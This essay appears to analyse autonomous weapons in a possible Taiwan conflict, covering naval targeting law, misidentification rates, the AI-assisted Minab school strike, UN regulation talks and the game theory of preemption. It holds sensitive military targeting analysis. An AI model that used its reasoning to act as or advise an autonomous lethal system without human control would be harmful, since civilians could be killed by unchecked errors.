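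An enemy warship is a military objective by its nature, and a navy may attack it without warning anywhere outside neutral waters. Its crew are combatants, so their deaths do not count in the proportionality calculation. Sinking an aircraft carrier may therefore raise no question of proportionality, unlike a missile strike on an air base that also kills 30 civilians in the flats next door.

Merchant ships are civilian objects until they do something that makes them military ones. Under the *San Remo Manual*, an enemy merchant ship becomes a lawful target if it:

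- lays mines, carries troops or supplies warships
- takes part in the enemy's intelligence gathering
- sails in a convoy under the protection of enemy warships
- refuses an order to stop or resists a search
- carries weapons that could damage a warship

A neutral merchant ship is harder to attack lawfully. A navy that merely suspects it of carrying contraband may attack only if the ship ignores a warning to stop. American naval doctrine also treats ships that sustain the enemy's war effort as possible targets, such as tankers carrying oil exports that fund that effort. The San Remo experts thought this went too far.

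Small coastal fishing boats have had special protection since before most of these rules existed. In 1900 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Navy had wrongly seized two of them, the *Paquete Habana* and the *Lola*, off Cuba during the war with Spain. A 1907 treaty confirmed the protection but withdrew it from boats that take any part in hostilities.

The law at sea relies more than the law on land on someone being present to ask questions. Navies traditionally stop, board and search a ship whose status is in doubt. A 1936 agreement required even submarines to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. An autonomous weapon can't read a cargo manifest or take a crew off. When it is unsure of a ship, it can only attack it or leave it alone, whereas a patrol vessel can order the ship to stop and see how it responds.

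Navies have exploited that assumption before. In the First World War, Britain sent out Q-ships, armed vessels disguised as harmless merchant ships, to lure German submarines to the surface and sink them. The trick was legal as long as the ship raised its true flag before firing. Q-ships gave submarine captains a reason to torpedo merchant ships without warning, although Germany had other reasons to do so.

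### A 1907 law for weapons that fire unattended

The closest existing treaty to one on autonomous weapons at sea is a 1907 convention on mines that explode when a ship touches them. Mines laid during the war between Russia and Japan in 1904 and 1905 kept sinking boats off the Chinese coast after the war ended. China's delegate told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that they had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians. The convention adopted there sets rules that depend on how much control the user keeps over the mines.

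A drifting mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo if it misses. States may not lay mines off an enemy's coast solely to stop commercial shipping, and if they can no longer watch over a minefield, they must announce the danger area as soon as military needs allow. Because a mine could not tell a warship from a fishing boat, the negotiators limited when and where it could do harm instead of requiring proof that it could distinguish between them.

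The convention's 1907 wording is outdated because modern mines react to a ship's sound or magnetic field and need no contact. According to the Belfer Center, General Dynamics is developing a mine called the Hammerhead that analyses the signatures of nearby ships to assess whether they are hostile and then launches a homing torpedo. The convention's principles still apply. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken customary law by mining Nicaragua's harbours without telling anyone where the mines were.

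If the one-hour rule had applied to autonomous submersibles, it would have prevented the disaster in Leys's South China Sea scenario, where a submersible that has not received news of a ceasefire sinks a Chinese cruiser. It would also have made the submersibles nearly useless, since they were meant to keep fighting after the satellites were gone. A limit of several days would be a compromise, and a time limit is much easier to test than a machine's judgement.

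Every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has accepted time limits of this kind on land by joining a 1996 treaty on landmines. Under the treaty, at least nine in ten of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The treaty excludes anti-ship mines, so unattended weapons at sea remain under the older and vaguer law.

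### How many civilians would be near Taiwan

The Belfer Center study argues that it would be easier to use autonomous weapons lawfully when defending Taiwan from an invasion than in most other wars. American forces in the Middle East often fought opponents who hid among civilians. Around Taiwan, the targets would be warships and landing craft in open water, and shipping companies would probably have rerouted their vessels as tension rose. Strikes on the Chinese mainland would raise many more legal concerns because of the people and civilian infrastructure there. The study adds that small drones carry smaller warheads than many conventional missiles and so may harm fewer people around a target, but this benefit depends on the drones hitting the right target.

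The argument about geography is sound for a large warship. A destroyer has a distinctive shape and radar signature, it has no civilian neighbours in the open sea, and no civilian owns anything quite like it. But the argument also assumes that everyone else will have left the area, which is doubtful.

Loftus and Freymann (2026), in *The Selection Problem*, expect the opposite. In their account, China can fill the sea with militia boats, ferries with both civilian and military uses, and merchant ships with missiles hidden in containers. They argue that software has made targets easy to find, so the difficulty is choosing among them with a limited number of missiles and little political tolerance for error. Allied forces would risk either attacking civilians or letting threats through. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Shifting Warfare Paradigms* also describes China's use of civilians and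 state-sponsored groups at sea, and argues that navies lack a clear method of targeting them.

The Belfer study contains much of the evidence against its own claim. In its blockade scenario, large numbers of militia vessels around the island make it harder to tell military boats from fishing boats. It also reports that by 2019 the Chinese armed forces could call on at least 63 civilian ferries built to carry vehicles. However, the study's optimism is about an invasion, and it predicts that Washington would keep fully autonomous weapons out of a blockade. The two works therefore disagree less than they appear to, and mainly about who would still be at sea on the day of an invasion.

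It is often easier to decide whether one of these vessels would be a lawful target than to identify it. A container ship with hidden anti-ship missiles is a lawful target because it can damage a warship. So is a ferry carrying troops, and probably an empty ferry returning for more troops, since its purpose is military. A ferry that could carry tanks but is taking families to an island is not a lawful target. From above, however, the armed container ship looks like any other container ship, and the ferry carrying troops looks like the one carrying families.

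Militia boats are harder to classify, even when someone has identified them. Chinese law counts the militia as part of the armed forces, but many of its members also fish for a living. A boat that reports the position of American ships to the Chinese navy loses its protection under the San Remo test. A camera can't show whom the crew is talking to, although a sensor that picks up radio signals might help.

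Loftus and Freymann propose that, before a war, the United States and its Pacific allies agree on a shared list of target types. The list would rank each type by its military value, the confidence an attacker needs before firing and the risk of escalation. They also recommend maritime exclusion zones, areas from which governments warn civilian ships away. Flag states (the countries where ships are registered) and marine insurers would help clear these zones, because few owners will send a ship where it is not insured.

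Under the *San Remo Manual*, the same law applies inside and outside an exclusion zone, so a trawler that strays into one is still protected from attack. Warships can be attacked outside a zone too. In 1982, during the Falklands War, a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside Britain's declared zone, killing 323 people, and most lawyers regard the ship as a legitimate target. A zone is useful because it reduces the number of innocent ships present. But insurers cannot make ships leave if Beijing orders them to stay, and China could send fishing crews into the zone on purpose. Using civilians as shields is illegal, but the attacker still has a duty to protect them.

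### Ten hostile boats among two hundred

Even accurate software can flag many innocent boats when most of the boats nearby are innocent. Suppose 200 small boats are near an American force and 10 of them are hostile. An autonomous weapon's software correctly identifies 95 percent of hostile boats and 95 percent of innocent ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the 10 hostile boats and 5 percent of the 190 innocent ones, which is also 9.5, so about half of the boats it flags are innocent. The table shows how this share changes with better software or different traffic.

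| Situation | Hostile boats flagged | Innocent boats flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hostile and 190 innocent, 95% accuracy | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| Same boats, 99% accuracy | 9.9 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Nine in ten innocent boats leave, 95% accuracy | 9.5 | 0.95 | 9% |
| Invasion fleet of 100 with 10 innocent boats, 95% accuracy | 95 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

The Patriot batteries had this problem in 2003, when few of the aircraft in the sky were enemy ones. Here, persuading nine in ten of the innocent boats to leave helps more than cutting the software's error rate by four-fifths. The last row roughly matches the invasion described in the Belfer study, and the first is closer to what Loftus and Freymann fear, so using the same weapon could be very discriminating in the invasion and reckless in the first row's situation.

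A second check would help if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Requiring two such systems to agree would reduce the innocent share in the first row to about 5 percent, but would miss one hostile boat in ten. Militia boats are often ordinary fishing boats, though, so a second sensor is likely to make the same mistakes as the first. A person studying the same blurred picture may do no better. A patrol boat that goes closer and hails the vessel gets new information, which is usually more useful than a second judgment of the same picture.

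It is unclear how sure the law requires an attacker to be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) observe in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that abstract discussions tend to assume a single threshold of certainty. No treaty gives a numerical threshold. Courts and military manuals apply the standard of what a reasonable commander would have believed with the information available. That depends on how much time the commander had and the consequences of a mistake in either direction. For example, a boat racing towards a destroyer justifies a quicker decision than one lying still ten kilometres away.

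Even so, a commander who knows that half of the flagged boats are probably fishing boats could hardly say that he had done everything feasible to verify them. He cannot estimate that share from testing figures alone, so he also needs to know the mix of traffic.

### A command centre in a city

An attacker may know exactly what an inland target is and still be unsure whether attacking it is lawful. The Belfer Center study describes a hypothetical Chinese command centre in an urban area. A swarm of autonomous weapons would have a 90 percent chance of destroying it and would kill 100 civilians. A strike by crewed fighters would have a 60 percent chance and would kill 50 civilians, but it would lose several American pilots.

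The swarm kills twice as many civilians per attempt as the crewed fighters, 100 against 50, but the gap is narrower per target destroyed. If each force repeats its attack until it succeeds, the swarm kills about 111 civilians on average (100 ÷ 0.9) and the fighters about 83 (50 ÷ 0.6). The fighters would kill more civilians per target destroyed only if they succeeded less than 45 percent of the time.

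Commanders could also send the fighters up to three times, stopping once the centre is destroyed. That plan would succeed 94 percent of the time and kill 78 civilians on average, so it does better than the swarm on both measures. But it would lose more pilots, and it depends on the Chinese staff staying in the building between attacks and on no more people arriving.

These figures are not enough to decide whether either strike is lawful, because they leave out the target's military value. Each attack has to satisfy the rule of proportionality by itself, so being less deadly than the alternative is not enough. A court might accept either strike if the centre is directing a landing at that moment, but even 10 deaths would be excessive, as would 50, if it runs a reserve unit's training schedule.

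The duty of precaution does require an attacker to compare options, but only feasible ones. If the staff will move within the hour, three successive raids are not feasible. Striking at night, when the offices next door are empty, might cause fewer deaths than either plan, in which case both could be unlawful. The pilots' deaths do not count as civilian harm, but the United States considers the safety of its own forces when deciding what is feasible. Lawyers disagree about how much extra risk a state may place on foreign civilians to spare its pilots.

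Military advantage and civilian lives have no common unit of measurement. According to the Belfer study, governments deliberately wrote the rule as a standard of judgement because a fixed ratio would be arbitrary. Armed forces do use numbers as warning signs. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike that they expected to kill 30 or more civilians. That threshold determined who had to judge the strike, but not whether it was legal. A programmer could make a drone abort attacks above a similar limit, which would prevent some unlawful attacks, but an attack below the limit could still be unlawful.

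The study also covers a case in which the swarm is the more precise option, with a 90 percent chance of success and 30 civilian deaths. The swarm would then be better on every measure, and a commander who had it ready but sent the bombers anyway might be breaking the law. The duty of precaution therefore favours whichever available means does the least harm, whether or not it uses human pilots, provided the estimates are sound.

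### The school in Minab

Estimates and databases can be badly wrong, and inland such errors may kill many people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials reported more than 150 deaths, about 120 of them schoolchildren. Amnesty International's *Those responsible for deadly and unlawful US strike on school* put the total at 168.

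The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images going back almost a decade showed walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound, and later a playground. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

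American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours while using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff produce and rank targets. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also mentioned the rushed timetable and cuts to civilian-protection staff. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

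Other accounts put less weight on AI. In March, officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) thought the cause was probably ordinary human error rather than new technology. They added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to help intelligence officers find points of interest but did not directly create targets. In July, CNN's sources said that the targeting platform had displayed repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence and that senior officers had bypassed them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). If that is right, the software did flag the problem, at least in general terms.

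No published evidence shows that an AI system decided to attack the school or first proposed it as a target. People had selected the location the Tomahawks flew to, so the attack was not autonomous, and human involvement did not save the children. There seems to be good evidence that a false database entry passed through a fast, partly automated process in which each participant could assume that someone or something else had checked it. An autonomous weapon given the same coordinates would have had the same error. If it had a good camera and instructions to look for playgrounds, it might have detected the error, which a Tomahawk had no means of doing.

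A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that American forces acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The mission also found that they knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and were reckless about it. Amnesty added that the school would have been empty if the attack had happened at night. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified Additional Protocol I, but the duty to verify a target binds both as customary law.

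Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have argued its case more fully. Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime is contested, since the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The answer matters for autonomous weapons because a commander who releases a swarm against a target list he knows is out of date may not intend to hit a school.

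The Pentagon has not accepted the finding. President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to withhold the internal report until after the November elections at the earliest, although officials described it as almost complete, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report does not appear to have been released since.

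Even a much more careful process would struggle to avoid mistakes at this pace. If each of 1,000 targets had an independent 0.1 percent chance of being a mislabeled civilian site, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 63 percent. Inland, these errors come from records that become outdated over months or years, and there is usually time to correct the records before a war. At sea, information becomes outdated in minutes, and the danger is confusing one moving vessel with another. More checking in peacetime could have saved the school in Minab, but it would do little to protect a fishing boat that sails among militia vessels on the morning of an attack.

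### Limits on targets and places

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, has proposed new rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants to prohibit those whose effects users cannot predict well enough and those that target people directly. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature and to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also limit how long and over what area such a weapon may operate and how many times it may strike, and would require people to be able to supervise it and switch it off in time.

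In a Taiwan crisis, these limits would separate targets more sharply than existing law does. They could allow an autonomous attack on a destroyer in a cleared stretch of sea, as long as a person could still intervene. They would not allow one on a ferry full of troops, which is a military target only because of how it is being used, even though a crewed aircraft could lawfully sink it. They might allow an attack on an air defence radar on an empty hillside, but not on an air base beside a city. The proposals would therefore rule out most autonomous strikes on inland targets, and strikes on most of the targets at sea that Loftus and Freymann worry about.

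They would also rule out the fully autonomous weapons that the Belfer study describes as necessary for Taiwan, because nobody could supervise those weapons or switch them off after their communications links were lost. The Red Cross would probably reply that mistakes are hardest to stop in those conditions. Limiting weapons to a fixed lifetime and a fixed area, as in the 1907 rules, would meet part of its concern and seems the likelier basis for agreement.

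### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states include every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. A group of government experts reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement but did not settle whether it would be binding.

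The convention's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November after overnight negotiations. Nearly 100 states had pressed for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections had already forced the cancellation of several meetings that week.

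The states gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal form. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement" and insisting that a binding treaty is still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

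Support is wider in the General Assembly, where states could instead start treaty talks by majority vote. Campaigners did something similar with anti-personnel landmines, leaving the consensus process and negotiating a ban in 1997. That treaty has saved many lives, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the nuclear powers could shape opinion and restrain their allies, but it would not bind either side in a crisis where an attack by such a weapon could lead to nuclear war.

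## Preemption and the decision to authorise autonomous weapons

Without a binding treaty, each government decides for itself when to release an autonomous weapon. In a crisis, that decision is tied to the decision whether to strike before the enemy does. A leader who thinks the side that moves first will win has a reason to want weapons that act fast and need no radio link. Even a leader who does not want to attack may want them, for fear that an enemy's first strike will cut communications with their forces.

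### When neither side can trust a deal

The best-known model of this problem comes from the political scientist James Fearon. His paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* starts with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. They would agree to leave each other alone, but there is no sheriff to enforce the agreement. The promise of future cooperation does not help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other will not live to retaliate.

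Now suppose that states A and B are in a dispute, and let *x* be the share of the prize that A would hold under a peaceful settlement. Let *p*₁ be A's chance of winning a war if A attacks first, and *p*₂ its chance if B attacks first. Let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B, as fractions of the value of the prize. A has no reason to attack if *x* is at least *p*₁ − *a*, and B has none if *x* is at most *p*₂ + *b*. Some value of *x* satisfies both only if

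*p*₁ − *p*₂ ≤ *a* + *b*.

In words, the gain in A's chance of victory from striking first must be no larger than the two sides' combined costs of war.

| Case | A's chance if it strikes first | A's chance if struck first | Cost to each side | Least A will accept | Most B will let A hold | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest advantage | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Yes |
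| Larger advantage | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | No |
| Modest advantage, cheaper war | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | No |

In the last two cases, an even split would still leave both states better off than a war they entered at the same moment. But A could do better by breaking the agreement and attacking by surprise, and any larger share for A would tempt B to do the same.

Autonomous weapons could move these numbers in either direction. A swarm that blinds an enemy's air defences in the first hour raises the chance of winning by striking first. Thousands of cheap drones scattered across islands would be hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so they make it safer to wait. The last row illustrates the worry about using force without risking crews. The odds are the same as in the first row, but both sides lose less by fighting, so there is no longer a deal that both would accept.

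Fearon's argument limits that worry. If attacking first reduces the attacker's losses but doesn't make the war easier to win, the range of possible deals shrinks but doesn't vanish. Drones that only spare pilots therefore can't make peace unenforceable unless attacking first also improves the odds of victory.

### What leaders bring to the numbers

The model assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but real leaders can only estimate them. In the first row, B has a 55 percent chance of winning if it attacks first. If B's leader wrongly puts that chance at 65 percent, B will let A hold at most 0.45, while A still demands 0.50, so B's overconfidence alone eliminates the range of settlements both would accept.

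Talking can fail to correct a state's mistaken estimate of its chances in a war. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders expected to win easily, while Japan's chief of staff estimated an even chance of victory if his forces attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan. Fearon points out that the Russians would not have believed a mere boast, and that explaining the plan would have ruined it. Revealing a swarm's software to prove its strength would create the same problem, because an adversary that saw how the software works could learn to defeat it.

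Fear of nuclear war raises each side's expected cost of fighting. Suppose each leader in the last row thinks that a war has a 1 percent chance of becoming nuclear and counts that outcome as a loss 30 times the value of the prize. This adds 0.30 to each side's cost, and any settlement that gives A between 0.25 and 0.80 becomes stable. A leader who is confident that a war over Taiwan would stay conventional leaves out that 0.30, so their cost returns to its value in the last row. A ruler who cares little about dead soldiers also assigns a lower cost to war.

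Untested weapons may also make leaders more cautious. Fearon argues that leaders who care mainly about survival may become less willing to fight if a new technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely. Nobody knows how a battle between two large autonomous forces would go, and that alone may deter some leaders from starting one.

Fearon himself doubts that leaders often reason as the extreme cases suggest. Even in July 1914, when European governments believed strongly in the value of attacking first, they did not conclude that this made war inevitable. They had been at peace with the same armies a month earlier. Military fears about timing became important only late in the crisis, and leaders weighed them against the political damage of looking like the aggressor. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, likewise concludes that first-strike advantages rarely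 outweigh the costs of war.

Smaller first-strike advantages can still narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, so that a bluff or misjudgement more easily leads to war. Fearon is more sceptical of Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He thinks two governments should be able to talk their way out if neither wants to attack unless the other does. That seems too hopeful for a crisis in which jamming has cut communications or an autonomous patrol has already fired.

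Fearon considers preventive motives more common than preemptive ones. Powell (2006) argues that in both cases a large, rapid shift in power makes a state doubt that today's bargain will hold. The shift comes from the first attack in preemption and from the rival's growing strength in prevention.

The timetable for fielding autonomous weapons therefore matters somewhat. The Pentagon announced its plans for a large drone force years before fully autonomous weapons are likely to be ready. If Chinese leaders believed that these weapons would make an invasion impossible, they would have a reason to invade before the weapons were ready. There is no public evidence that they reason this way, and the Belfer Center study argues that the weapons are unlikely to change the military balance soon. But a government can believe it is losing its chance to act even if its rival's programme is behind schedule.

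### The law on striking first

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territory or political independence, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, though China, Russia and the United States can each veto this. Article 51 also preserves the right of self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs".

Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act before the attack occurs. Leys sets out both sides in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*. Yoram Dinstein reads Article 51 as excluding preventive force, though he would let a state intercept an attack that the enemy has irrevocably committed itself to. Thomas Franck thought it absurd to require a state to wait for a first blow that might decide the war.

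Those who accept some right to strike first usually rely on the *Caroline* test. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

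Lawyers often call a strike that meets this test anticipatory self-defence, which roughly matches what political scientists mean by preemption. Some use "preemptive self-defence" more loosely to mean a strike against preparations that will soon become an attack. The case for striking at a more distant threat is much weaker. Under this test, an American strike on missile launchers about to fire at Taiwan might be lawful, but a strike on a port because China might invade next year would not be.

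Taiwan adds a complication because it is not a UN member, and China regards the dispute as an internal matter. The Belfer study argues that customary law gives Taiwan a right of self-defence anyway and that Washington could plausibly invoke it. A blockade is an act of war, but the study predicts that Washington would avoid declaring that an armed conflict has begun, to leave room for a settlement.

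### A machine that judges an attack to be imminent

The *Caroline* test requires a judgement about what an adversary is about to do. An autonomous weapon mostly detects signs of an attack, such as a radar locking on or a missile launcher moving. China's October 2024 exercise around Taiwan involved 153 aircraft and 43 ships, and much of what sensors recorded would look the same on the first day of a blockade. Every Chinese exercise that engineers could use as training data ended without an invasion, so they would have no real example of one to train the software on.

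One of the legal difficulties Leys identifies is that a state claiming self-defence has to prove the facts, as the International Court of Justice held in a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. An Israeli Harpy that detects a hostile radar and dives into it destroys its own record of why it attacked, so its owner has no record to offer as evidence unless the Harpy transmitted the data first.

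Honest error is not much of a defence either. The court applies an objective standard, judging whether force was necessary and giving little weight to whether someone believed it was. Leys expects autonomous weapons to strengthen this tendency, because investigators can interview a soldier about what she thought she saw but can't get a reliable account from a complex AI model. He sees a benefit in this, since states would have a reason to build weapons that keep good records.

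It is also uncertain whether an attack on a machine justifies shooting back at people. The law of self-defence requires the response to be proportionate to the attack, which is a separate rule from the one on civilian harm. Leys argues that if an incoming missile threatens only the drone, and returning fire would endanger a crew, the drone may have to be sacrificed. However, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, assumes that an attack on property can count as an armed attack.

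A government embarrassed by a mistaken shot could argue that the machine exceeded its authority and that the state itself had not used force, and Leys thinks states would have an interest in saying so. The argument seems weak when the state chose the weapon, the place and the settings. It seems equally weak when the state adopted the machine because it leaves no time for deliberation, then uses the lack of deliberation as a defence.

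Leys is more optimistic overall than this list suggests. He believes that autonomous weapons could prevent unintended wars if they followed suitable rules. One of his proposals is "first-blow absorption" by swarms. A warship's captain who waits for the first missile may lose the ship and everyone aboard, whereas a commander with 500 drones can lose ten, learn that the attack is real and still have 490. Autonomy could therefore make it easier to wait, provided that the drones are programmed to do so.

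### What a president might approve over Taiwan

The Belfer study makes the most specific predictions about authorisation. It predicts that the president will make the final decision, because a novel weapon that misfired could escalate the crisis. Its lead author, Eric Rosenbach, was chief of staff at the Pentagon from 2015 to 2017, and he and his co-authors want the United States to build these weapons. Their predictions are informed policy analysis, and no experiment or precedent tests them directly.

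The authors consider a blockade China's most likely strategy, and they think an American president would be unlikely to authorise full autonomy in one. The United States would probably respond with surveillance, escorts for merchant ships and a counter-blockade, all of which crewed or remotely piloted craft can carry out. It would also be hard to write instructions that were neither too aggressive nor too passive. When each side is trying to make the other back down without a war, leaders will want to judge for themselves whether the other side has crossed a line.

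The study also considers an autonomous tripwire, in which weapons have orders to attack any Chinese vessel that enters Taiwan's waters. As in the thought experiment about an automated blockade of Cuba, this works only if the other side believes the orders are real. The authors doubt that Washington could prove it had given them. If Beijing thought the tripwire was a bluff, it could test it gradually, sending a coast guard cutter first and a frigate later. A machine that sank the cutter would start a war over a minor probe, and Beijing could exploit any exception made for cutters.

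The paper's argument is incomplete because it lists advanced smart mines, which it expects policymakers to allow during a blockade, among semi-autonomous weapons. A mine like the Hammerhead would determine without human input whether a ship is hostile, so it is in effect an autonomous weapon, and a field of such mines is a tripwire. A president could therefore reject autonomous drones as too risky but, because navies have used mines for over a century, approve smart mines that carry much the same risks.

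A further scenario falls between a blockade and an invasion. China attacks Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island less than four kilometres from the mainland at its nearest point. The United States and Taiwan send in small drones, and Taiwanese commanders direct the strikes. This is meant to hurt the attackers without an open fight between American and Chinese forces. It would also spare the president from authorising American troops to fire. Beijing might still treat the strikes as American, particularly if the drones came from American vessels in the Strait.

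According to the paper, preemptive strikes on the Chinese mainland are unlikely unless an invasion looks certain and imminent. Once an invasion is clearly under way, the president would "almost certainly" approve strikes there with both traditional and autonomous weapons.

The difficult decision would come between those two points. The study assumes that American intelligence would give enough warning and show whether China was preparing a blockade or an invasion. But it also says a blockade could turn into an invasion with less warning, because the Chinese warships would already be at sea. China has about 1,000 short-range missiles that can reach Taiwan in eight minutes. A president who waited for certainty might therefore get it only when the missiles landed, but acting on a strong suspicion could mean attacking a country that was still bluffing.

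Paul Scharre, whose work Leys cites, argues that a crisis may make governments that normally avoid autonomous weapons more willing to deploy them, because they want to keep their soldiers out of danger. This is the opposite of the study's prediction for a blockade. The study's "almost certainly" may also be too strong, since CSIS warned after its 2023 invasion wargames that planners should not count on permission to strike the mainland even in the middle of a war.

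Scharre's argument is more convincing for patrols and the defence of ships than for weapons that hunt for targets, and the players in the Stanford and Hoover wargame were also reluctant to allow full autonomy. On strikes against the mainland, the CSIS warning seems sounder, because a president would be deciding whether to bomb a nuclear power, and it would matter less whether a pilot or a machine did it.

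Military plans could also bring forward the decision to authorise autonomous weapons. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones as soon as a Chinese fleet began to cross, to gain time for other forces to arrive. The Belfer paper calls for weapons to be in position near Taiwan before a conflict starts. In Fearon's terms, storing drones in a few depots would raise the value of a Chinese first strike. Spreading them over hundreds of sites would reduce that value but put them in the custody of more officers.

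### Control in Beijing

Much less is known about how China would decide. The Communist Party insists on absolute control of the armed forces, and Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission. China has historically stored most of its nuclear warheads apart from its missiles, which makes an unauthorised launch difficult. This suggests a strong preference for central control, at least over nuclear weapons.

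A military alert in October 1969 may have reinforced it. China's leaders feared a Soviet surprise attack after months of border fighting, and Defence Minister Lin Biao ordered the armed forces, including the small nuclear force, onto high alert. This showed Mao that someone else could give such an order. Historians disagree about whether he had approved it in advance, but many believe that it deepened his distrust of Lin.

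Central control could make a ruler more or less willing to authorise autonomous weapons. A ruler who distrusts his officers might refuse to let any weapon fire without permission, but he might also prefer a machine because it cannot defect, refuse an order or plot against him. Xi Jinping has removed many of his most senior generals since 2023, which makes both possibilities more plausible.

China's official statements leave its options open. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, which Leys quotes, China warned that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold of war and make wars more frequent. But the same paper defined as unacceptable only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could evolve beyond human expectations. A drone with an off switch would fall outside that definition. The Pentagon has reported that China is building the ability to launch nuclear missiles on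 warning of an attack, which would leave its leaders less time to exercise the control they value.

### How often leaders have struck first

The historical record suggests that fear of an imminent attack seldom causes wars. If it often did, faster weapons would be a serious danger. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and classed only three as preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

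Three in 67 is about 4 percent, and even that figure depends on disputed cases. Fearon gives first-strike fears a smaller part in the events of 1914 than Reiter does. China had several motives in Korea, including a longer-term fear of American forces on its border. But Reiter counted wars rather than crises, so his figure can't show how often leaders who expected an attack chose to strike first, which is the number that matters for a president during a crisis.

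On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir knew that Egypt and Syria would almost certainly attack that day. Her military chief wanted to bomb Syria first, but she refused, chiefly because she feared that Israel would lose American support if it appeared to have started the war. Israel had chosen preemption in a similar position six years earlier. It seems to have decided differently in 1973 because of the political damage that striking first would do, and because it was more confident that it could absorb a first blow.

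Both of these restraints could apply over Taiwan. The United States would need Japan's cooperation and could lose it by striking first. China would have to consider how an unprovoked attack on American forces would affect its trade and whether other countries would join the war. If an autonomous weapon fired first, the country that deployed it would face the political consequences without anyone having weighed them.

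Reiter's finding that preemption is rare is good evidence that leaders are reluctant to strike first, but it gives no assurance about machines that leaders have authorised to do so. None of the wars in his data involved two forces that could fight for days without orders. The low rate of preemption also reflects the time leaders had to worry about allies and public opinion, and automation could remove some of that time.

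### Delegating for fear of being struck first

Some leaders have given up some control over nuclear weapons without planning to attack. In 1957 President Eisenhower approved instructions that let senior commanders use nuclear weapons if the country came under attack and they could not reach him in time. The detailed orders went out in 1959. He had already allowed air defence units, which would have had only minutes to act, to use nuclear-armed missiles against incoming bombers.

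Eisenhower publicly rejected preventive war. He delegated authority to use nuclear weapons mainly because a Soviet strike might kill him or cut off his commanders, though he worried that an officer might misuse that authority. His motives were not wholly defensive, because American war plans of the period allowed for a strike on the Soviet Union once a Soviet attack seemed certain.

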